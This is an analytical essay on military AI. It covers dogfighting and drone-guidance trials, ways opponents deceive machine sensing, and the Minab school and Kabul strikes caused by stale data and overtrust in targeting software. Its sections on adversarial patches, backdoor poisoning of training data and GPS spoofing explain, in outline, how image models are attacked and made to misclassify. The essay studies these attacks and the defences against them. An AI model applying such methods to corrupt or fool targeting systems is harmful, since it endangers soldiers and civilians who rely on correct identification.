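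The program did well partly by flying straight at its opponent and shooting accurately in the brief moment before they passed. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft could collide, so the pilot had little practice against them. The simulator also gave the program the exact position and speed of the other aircraft at every instant. A real pilot has to find the opponent first, and can lose sight of it in the sun's glare or behind a wing. The result is strong evidence that software can aim and manoeuvre better than a person when it has perfect information, but it does not show how well software would perform with less.

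DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. The programs first flew it in December 2022 and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision, and would have closed about 130 metres in a quarter of a second, an ordinary human reaction time. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that software could fight at close range within safety rules, but DARPA did not publish a score, so they are not evidence that it would win.

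Newer trials have moved to longer distances, where fighter pilots cannot see each other. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Centaur, an AI program from the German company Helsing. The program steered the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In one of the trials, the opponent was a real Gripen. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes a minute to cover 60 km, and a pilot must judge when to shoot and when to turn away. This depends less on fast reflexes than on quick calculation, which software is also good at.

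In December 2025 an uncrewed MQ-28, which Boeing developed in Australia, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. At such distances there was time to request authorisation. In all of these trials, everyone knew beforehand which aircraft was the opponent, so the software never had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile. People or machines got that decision wrong over Kuwait in 2003 and apparently again in 2026.

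### Drones that lose their control link

A small attack drone in Ukraine is slow by comparison, flying at perhaps 100 km an hour while its pilot watches through its camera. CSIS found that Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target from about 1 km away on average in combat. At that speed, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, and a person can easily steer for that long if the radio link holds.

A drone often loses its radio link to the pilot before it reaches the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, at least over open ground. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it, the jamming reaches the drone 10,000 times more strongly than the pilot's commands do. Even without jamming, the video may break up in the last few seconds, because hills, trees and buildings come between the drone and the pilot as it dives.

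Terminal guidance software bridges this gap. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands control to the software. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it again in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. If the link then fails, the drone continues towards the target. A person has chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Michael Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that AI safety researchers worry mainly about a different kind of software, which itself selects whom to attack.

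Ukraine's security service described a similar arrangement after its raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Operators flew the drones remotely, and drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes under software control.

The popularity of a much simpler solution suggests that reaction speed is not the main motive. Both armies now fly large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. A person steers these drones all the way to impact, so the fibre does not compensate for slow human reflexes. But it adds weight, limits range and snags on trees, which gives armies one reason to want the software as well.

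The software may greatly improve the hit rate, but estimates of the rate without it vary. CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, and cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. RUSI, a defence research institute in London, estimated early that year that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian drones of this type reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, published his own count in June 2025. His team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of the flights it launched, but on only 20 to 30 per cent of those its commanders requested, because bad weather, faults and jamming prevented many from taking off.

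If the software hits 75 per cent of the time, it hits five times as often as a pilot with a 15 per cent hit rate, but less than twice as often as Jajcay's team. The 75 per cent rate also cannot apply to every mission. Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting locks on to fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. If so, fewer than four missions in ten would succeed, even if three-quarters of the locked-on drones hit. Pilots presumably also hand over to the software when the target is large and clear, and some of those attacks would have succeeded without it.

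A unit could test the software by fitting it to half of its drones at random and counting every mission, including the cancelled ones. It would also need to record what each drone hit, because once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off an attack on a lorry that turns out to be an ambulance, or notice that the software has switched to the vehicle behind.

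## How opponents deceive and degrade machine sensing

Opponents can make a target harder for a machine to recognise by hiding it, surrounding it with decoys, marking it with a pattern that makes a model misread it, or tampering with the data used to train the model. Hiding and cheap decoys have the best record in war, and they deceive people as well as software. The patterns work very well in computer tests, but outdoor tests have given mixed results and nobody has publicly shown one working in combat.

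### Hiding and jamming

Hiding a target defeats the detection step. If a tank is inside a barn, no light or heat from it reaches the camera, so both software and an analyst watching the video will miss it. When the camera picks up some trace of the tank, people can do better than software, because they notice things that look odd even if they don't look like a target.

The best-known example of people deceiving machine sensing comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* and is retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of a DARPA system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a fir tree in front of him.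 A DARPA official remembered hearing giggles from the box throughout, so a human sentry would very likely have noticed it. The Marines had deliberately created a distribution shift, because the model had learned to detect people walking and they approached in other ways. Scharre cautioned in 2023 that AI had already advanced since the test.

Odd clues can mislead people too. In 1999, during NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, an American A-10 pilot saw mud tracks leading from freshly dug earthworks to a large metal barn and inferred that tanks were inside. The pilot, Haun, describes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) how he returned in 2010 to six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed every report of a vehicle he had identified by eye, but they did not confirm his inference about the barn.

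Serbian troops hid from NATO's pilots by moving at night or under cloud, parking tanks between buildings, and driving stolen civilian cars that NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. By the 38th day of the air campaign, NATO had confirmed strikes on only 11 of the about 350 tanks in Kosovo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). Bad weather and a shortage of aircraft also contributed to the low count.

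A jammer hides a target from radar by drowning the echo in noise. The radar's pulse travels out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the jammer's noise travels one way and weakens only with the square. If the jammer is on the target itself, a radar 40 km away receives 16 times as much noise relative to the echo as a radar 10 km away, so moving closer can make the target visible again. But jamming also reveals that something is there.

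### Decoys

When a decoy works, the system correctly detects an object but misclassifies it. Human analysts often make the same mistake, because people were building decoys to fool the human eye long before software examined images.

NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns in Kosovo. The Independent reported that it confirmed 93, attributed 19 to double counting and nine to decoys, and could not settle the other 60. If NATO was right about the 93, decoys drew between 5 and 38 per cent of these strikes, depending on how many of the unsettled cases were decoys. NATO's survey suggests that hiding protected more tanks than decoys did, although headlines such as The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* had given the impression that NATO mostly bombed dummies. The Serbian commander had said he lost only 13 tanks. Both sides had reason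 to skew their numbers, but NATO's survey team found 26 wrecks beyond repair, twice the Serbian total, so 13 looks too low.

Decoys have worked better in Russia's war on Ukraine. In 2022, wooden copies of American rocket launchers drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to a Ukrainian official in a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. The steel company Metinvest has made dummy howitzers and radars, and Russia has destroyed hundreds of them. A Metinvest spokesman said in Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons* that the company wants its decoys hit as soon as possible, because the drones and missiles that hit them cost far more than the decoys do.

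Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October, and still had working ones. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American air-defence officers who want their own army to use more decoys, treats this as proof that decoys work. Some of the claims may have been propaganda, which would weaken the inference. The officers' account of how the decoys work is more useful. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, on which painted wood and salvaged parts can pass for a real battery. Soldiers stay near a decoy and move its pieces as a real crew would. Even an analyst who spots the fake has lost time, during which the real battery can fire or move.

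Russia uses decoy drones, such as the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, to exhaust air defences. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar pulses back towards their source, which makes a small drone look like an armed Shahed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that decoys make up half of Russian swarms. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives figures for two large raids that suggest a slightly lower share. Russia launched 635 drones on 22–23 December, including 400 strike drones, and 519 on 26–27 December, including 300 strike drones. The rest, presumably mostly decoys, made up 37 and 42 per cent of the raids.

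Each decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Better classification would help, but Ukraine has also reduced the cost of mistakes with its Sting interceptor drone. Each Sting costs $2,500, so Ukraine could use four on a $10,000 decoy and break even.

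Opponents can fake signals as well as objects. In January 2025, Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, did not know whether Russian troops held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three people leaving a bunker to search the trench, and the Ukrainians learned who held it. The software that logs and translates intercepted calls would have passed this one on faster than a human listener, but with no better means of detecting that it was false.

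Decoys also weaken the usual remedy for false alarms, which is to have a person check the machine's flags. In the earlier road example, analysts confirmed about eight launchers an hour and let through almost no harmless vehicles, because whatever fooled the detector did not usually fool them. Suppose the enemy adds 40 decoys that pass the detector and the analysts as often as real launchers do. The detector flags 36 of them. The analysts spend 54 more minutes checking and confirm about 32 of the decoys as launchers, so only one in five confirmed targets is real.

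### Patterns that make a model misclassify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The bound *ε* keeps the change small, for instance by allowing no pixel to change by more than 1 per cent of the full brightness range.

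Such a tiny change can matter because a model adds up evidence from many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. Changing every pixel by 0.01 at random shifts the total by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken the others to raise the total, or do the reverse to lower it. Either way, the total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far. That is enough to turn a score of +0.5 into −0.5 and remove the "tank" label, though a person comparing the two pictures would notice no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly over small changes.

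In war, an attacker can rarely edit the enemy's images and has to change the object instead, usually by putting a printed patch on a vehicle. The patch's size is limited, but its colours can be as vivid as the printer allows. The patch has to work from every height and angle, so its designer picks the pattern that causes the largest average error over many simulated views.

That requirement is the main reason attacks that work on a computer work less well in the field. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked a model that outlines vehicles in simulated aerial pictures. When they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures.

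Distance and angle weakened the decal further. Viewed from almost straight above, it worked 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but less than 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres, because each pixel covers more of the decal at greater distance and the fine pattern blurs. Across all heights, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The decal had little effect on a second kind of software, detectors that draw boxes around vehicles. It beat them at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size did. At least half of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof.

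Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The attack never worked in 21 pairs of pictures taken within the simulated range of heights. This result is not decisive, because the simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12 per cent. If the pictures were independent, a decal with that success rate would fail in all 21 pairs about 7 per cent of the time.

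Results with full-size cars are more favourable to the attacker. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips did better, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, against 73 per cent for the roof patch. Outdoors, from about 40 metres up, the roof patch was more effective, cutting confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, against 25 to 57 per cent for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch worked better outdoors because it moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect. Simulating fog, rain and snow during design made the patches less effective, although it should have made them more robust.

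At the upper end of its range, the roof patch would cut a vehicle's detection score from 0.9 to about 0.3, below the threshold many operators would set. However, these results are weak evidence about current software, because the detector was YOLOv3, from 2018, and the table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by another team. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that existing patches for hiding people also work poorly when the lighting, angle or surroundings change.

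Both vehicle studies gave the attacker full knowledge of at least one model. An army could get that knowledge by capturing a drone with its software intact. Otherwise it would have to design a patch against a substitute model, and the patch might not work on the real one. A garish patch on a lorry's roof is unlikely to hide the lorry from a person, and may draw attention to it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that some of these patterns look suspicious, and describes others that use the colours of the surroundings to fool people as well.

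Opponents can also use cruder disguises that need no computer. Since 2023 satellite pictures have shown Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Some missiles recognise a target by comparing the view ahead with stored images, and tyres break up the aircraft's outline. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have "difficulty identifying that that's a plane" when there are tyres on the wings, according to The Defense Post. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but Business Insider points out that Moore was speaking generally and did not mention the Russian aircraft. TWZ's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* reports that Russia also blacked out large parts of its Black Sea warships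 at about the time Ukraine began firing Storm Shadow missiles. Nobody has published evidence that either measure made a missile miss, and people recognised the tyre-covered bombers in the satellite pictures at once.

### Corrupting the data

An opponent who can alter a model's training data can plant a weakness, known as a backdoor, before the model enters service. Suppose someone slips 100 pictures of tanks into a collection of 10,000, each showing a tank with a white triangle on its turret and labelled "lorry". The model may learn that a triangle means a lorry. It will score well in tests, because the test pictures contain no triangles, and fail only when the enemy paints triangles on its tanks. An analyst would recognise such a tank, but may never check the image if the software has already labelled it a lorry. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) cites academic work from 2022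 and 2023 on backdoors in models that analyse satellite images.

Decoys can also corrupt training data, and more easily, because they require no break-in. A force that destroys a wooden decoy, thinking it is a Patriot, will probably label the video "Patriot" and train its next model on it. That model will then be more likely to identify decoys as Patriots. The risk grows when developers train on millions of frames of combat footage, because nobody can check each label against the wreckage.

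Satellite navigation signals are reference data too. A transmitter that imitates the satellites can make a drone miscalculate its own position, and the coordinates it reports for a target will then be wrong. The video is still genuine and the classifier's label correct, so an analyst would have to compare the view with a map to notice the error.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A test score is an average over conditions the testers chose, but in war the opponent strongly influences the conditions. A hypothetical launcher detector shows how much this can matter.

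| Where the launcher is | Share of test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 70% | 95% |
| Under trees | 20% | 60% |
| Under trees and a net | 10% | 20% |

The software's average detection rate is about 80 per cent, but it drops to 20 per cent if every launcher crew parks under trees and puts up a net. Bad weather also lowers accuracy, but it occurs regardless of the software's weaknesses, whereas an opponent looks for the conditions in which the software detects least and stays in them. A weakness also helps an opponent more against software than against people, because 10,000 drones running the same model all share a blind spot, while ten analysts have different ones.

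Worst-case tests should cover the disguises, places and weather in which an enemy could still do its job, and the lowest score should be reported beside the average. Covering every possible hiding place would not be sensible, since no camera can find a launcher in a tunnel. A launcher under a net has to come out to fire, but an enemy can keep weapons hidden if its task doesn't require them. Haun argues that the Serbs could leave their tanks hidden because NATO was not threatening a ground invasion. They went on driving Kosovo Albanians from their homes with rifles and stolen cars. An army facing a ground attack would have had to bring its tanks out.

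Militaries have only begun to test machine sensing with red teams, which are groups that play the enemy. DARPA is building one to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's official summary, acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial patches in operational settings, so the risk on the battlefield remains largely unknown. AFCEA describes a plan that includes four exercises over nine months, with tests on unmanned ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the teams to consider effects on several sensors, because the ground vehicles carry laser scanners as well as cameras and the drones carry thermal cameras. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract in May that includes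 field tests. No scores are public yet. The lack of proven attacks is weak evidence that fielded systems are safe, since few people outside the laboratory have tried to break them.

### Who adapts faster

Combining sensors makes deception more expensive. A wooden decoy of a Patriot battery has no warm generator and sends out no radar pulses, so a builder who wants to fool both a thermal camera and a radio receiver has to add a heater and a transmitter. Ukrainian crews use a cheaper method: they keep their real radars quiet much of the time, so that silence no longer gives a decoy away.

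An opponent can also exploit the rule for combining sensors. If software flags a launcher only when two sensors agree, a decoy has to fool both, but a real launcher can escape by hiding from either one. Letting either sensor trigger a flag makes launchers harder to hide, but a decoy then has to fool only one sensor. A force can choose the rule that suits its aims, but no rule of this kind is best against both hiding and decoys.

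Retraining can be quick, as NGA's field-built detectors show, and an update can reach every drone in a fleet at once, whereas opponents have to rebuild or repaint decoys one by one. Maurin, who now runs a company that sells decoys, accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. He also says that he is proposing how decoys affect automated classifiers and has not observed it. But as Xataka On's *Russia Has Been Camouflaging Some of Its Fighters and Bombers With Tires* points out, developers can retrain a model on pictures of aircraft with tyres, and the enemy can then cover the aircraft with something else.

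If an opponent changes its disguise every *D* days and the software takes *R* days to catch up, the software is out of date *R*/*D* of the time. A force that needs a week to catch up is out of date about a quarter of the time against an opponent who changes monthly, and all the time against one who changes every five days. That week has to cover noticing the disguise, collecting pictures of it, retraining the model, checking it and getting approval to use it.

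Noticing a deception is often the hardest part of countering it, because the deceiver gets better feedback. A decoy's crew know it has worked as soon as a missile hits it, while the people who fired the missile think they have hit a real target. In the Modern War Institute's account of a typical Patriot decoy, Russian bloggers re-examine the strike video only after a Patriot shoots down a missile in the same area the next day. They then spot wooden interceptors and a man calmly driving up in a tow truck. A force that routinely rechecked its strike videos and passed the results to its developers could catch up much sooner.

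Deceivers have had the advantage so far. Haun found that tactics used against the Serbs in Kosovo rarely worked for more than a few days before the Serbs adjusted. Russia began using decoy drones in 2024, and Maurin reports that they still made up half of its swarms in October 2026. Russia would have little reason to keep building them if Ukraine could reliably ignore them. The US Army seems to have drawn the same lesson. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming one of the main jobs of the Army's uncrewed vehicles. But none of these examples shows how long a new disguise keeps working against a model that developers retrain every week. Maurin writes of a "window of first exposure", but neither army in Ukraine has published how many days it lasts.

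## Ambiguous targets and missing context

Even without enemy deception, a detector's correct label may not settle whether an object should be attacked. On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab after officers relied on a record that still listed the building as part of a military base. In Kabul in 2021, an American team watched a car for eight hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and killed him and nine of his relatives. In both cases the missiles hit the intended target, but the planners had misidentified it.

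### What a sensor cannot detect

A camera records what an object looks like, but the decision to attack often depends on facts that appearance doesn't reliably reveal. A barracks that becomes a school may keep its walls and roof, and a detector that marks buildings will correctly mark it as a building before and after the change. A roof hides the people under it from ordinary and infrared cameras, and a count of people entering in the morning may be wrong by noon. Intentions are even harder to see. Video of a man lifting heavy containers into a car looks the same whether they hold explosives or water.

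The law of war adds conditions that an image can't settle on its own, and detecting a building with 99 per cent confidence establishes almost none of them. Attackers may strike only military objectives, and only if the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the United States appeared not to have done at Minab. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers who are in doubt about a school to presume that it is not in military use.

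Context sometimes leaves visible traces, such as playground markings or parents waiting at a gate. Software can report these if its developers trained it to, and an analyst can spot them, but only if someone thinks to look for them.

### Prediction and judgment

The best-known account of why this matters for military AI is *Prediction and Judgment*, by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022). They argue that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-making because it takes over only one part of it. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their four parts of a decision as data about a situation, prediction (interpreting the data), judgment (choosing how to act in line with one's goals and values) and action.

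Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When a product becomes cheap, the things people use with it usually become more valuable, as cheap cars raised the demand for roads. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgment to become more valuable in the same way, but warn that both may be in short supply in war. Enemies hide and falsify data, and people on the same side can disagree about their goals.

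A simple rule separates prediction from judgment. Let *p* be the probability that a building is military, *B* the benefit of destroying it if it is, and *H* the harm of destroying it if it is civilian. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm of hitting a school is nine times the benefit of hitting a warehouse, the commander needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the building is a warehouse. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the commander needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. Software can estimate the probability that the building is a warehouse, but it cannot work out from satellite images, however many it has, how to weigh the harm against the benefit. Its estimate may also be high and wrong, however quickly it is produced, if all the data on the building is ten years old. The threshold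 is only a minimum, since the law can forbid an attack that meets it.

In a passage that the website OODA Loop reprints, Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect of easier prediction on decisions "indeterminate". They forecast that armed forces that adopt AI will become more complex, because they will need people to manage data and exercise judgment, and that opponents will attack both the data and the judgment. They expect wars fought with AI to bring uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy instead of rapid robotic victories.

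### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on the edge of a walled compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The building had been part of the base until the IRGC fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others were local children, many from Iran's Baluch minority.

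The change was visible from above. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. The school was also easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how much the school had put online, and Semafor adds that Iranian business listings included it.

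Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am on 28 February, a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

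Accounts of the time of the strike differ. The provincial governor put it at about 10.45, but a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11.16. She said a second followed less than a minute later, according to Airwars' record of the incident, *USIR260228a* (2026). A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved pupils into the prayer room for shelter after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

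The missiles almost certainly did not stray. Reuters found that between 28 February and 2 March, the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places struck within 5 km. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded from the pattern of damage that the school was hit in a precision attack on the base.

Counts of the dead have varied, partly because Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. Early on, the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 children had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120 (Amnesty International, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the highest total in March. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official figure after an investigation that included DNA tests. Airwars spent months matching names across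 independent sources. It arrived at the same numbers as a UN fact-finding mission, whose figures appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | not broken down |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
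| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157, all named | 123, none older than 13 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable minimum because it is based on names that others can check. Airwars keeps 168 as the upper end of its range. Twenty-six of the adults it identified worked at the school.

### How the old record survived

According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary American investigation found that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains why the data was outdated. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

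In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database entry, and the people who developed targets never learned that it was a school. The imagery these target developers used was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared, and a careful look at it might have shown that the building was a school.

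The Pentagon had received warnings about the general problem, if not about this building. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the database had long-standing deficiencies. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that it was well known there that this list was out of date. The center was working on an update until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

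A better detector will not reduce the number of out-of-date records, because detectors don't cause them. If one site in 200 changes its use each year, about 34 records in every 1,000 will be wrong after seven years without updates, and about 95 after 20 years. Most of the wrong records will concern empty buildings or warehouses, but some may concern schools.

Finding such errors takes staff. Erfan, whose newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, reports, citing the Bloomberg investigation, that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten to one, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the attack. If comparing a record with a recent image takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. Ten people could do that in just over three working days, while one person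 would need more than a month.

American targeting doctrine also includes an optional step, called vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

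### Old data or too much trust in software

In March, Semafor's sources, including former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. By their account, the compound probably came from CENTCOM's long-standing target list, and analysts had missed both the new walls in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, but they had little reason to doubt it without comparing old and new images. Semafor called it an error that AI would be unlikely to make, since software can compare images and search public records far more widely than people can.

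In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software, citing people who had been involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to compile target lists from hours to minutes. Erfan adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not.

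Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists three causes: outdated intelligence, the staff cuts and overreliance on Maven. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

It is also unclear which part of Maven recommended the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Katrina Manson reports that language models speed up decisions but do not find the targets. A simple database query would have been enough to return the building, because the database already listed it as an IRGC facility.

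The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Both start with the old record. If staff had compiled the list by hand from the same database, the school would very probably have been on it, because people had repeatedly reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged. Maven was therefore probably not necessary for the mistake. But it may have removed the last good chance to catch the error, if staff would have used some of the hours they once spent on each list to look at a recent image, or if they skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but that such systems amplify existing failures.

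Bloomberg's sources spoke later than Semafor's and were closer to the evidence, so their claim that Maven recommended the site is more credible. It is harder to judge from anonymous accounts how much difference the recommendation made. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The new function shows that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the old version caused the strike.

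The Pentagon's full findings could resolve much of this, especially if they showed what Maven displayed about the site, how old the image was and how long anyone looked at it. Members of Congress pressed for their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon has apparently still not published them. The most American officials have publicly acknowledged is that the explosion "correlated" with their strikes on the base, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

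Lotz (2026) reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. American intelligence expected another attack, perhaps using a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August a drone crew followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Ahmadi loaded containers of water into the car. The crew mistook them for explosives and fired a missile when he reached home, killing ten people. Seven were children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns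 to protect civilians in war.

The team had live video for eight hours, so the data was not stale, and software was not generating targets faster than people could check them. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes (The Intercept, 2021). Said interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law, though the full report is classified (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021).

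An invented example shows how hours of surveillance can make a team overconfident. Suppose a city has 10,000 white saloon cars, one of which carries a bomb. The team sees a driver stop at a suspicious address, load heavy containers and pick up several passengers.

| Behaviour | Chance if the driver is a bomber | Chance if the driver is innocent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the suspicious address | 90% | 1% | 90 |
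| Loads heavy containers | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Picks up passengers | 80% | 40% | 2 |

If the three observations are independent, they multiply the odds that this driver is the bomber by 90 × 10 × 2 = 1,800. The odds began at about 1 to 10,000, so they are now 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15 per cent. A team that started by assuming even odds that it had the right car would reach 99.9 per cent from the same observations. Seeing further stops and more containers would only make that team more confident. Watching for longer would correct its error only if it saw something that an innocent driver is much more likely to do than a bomber.

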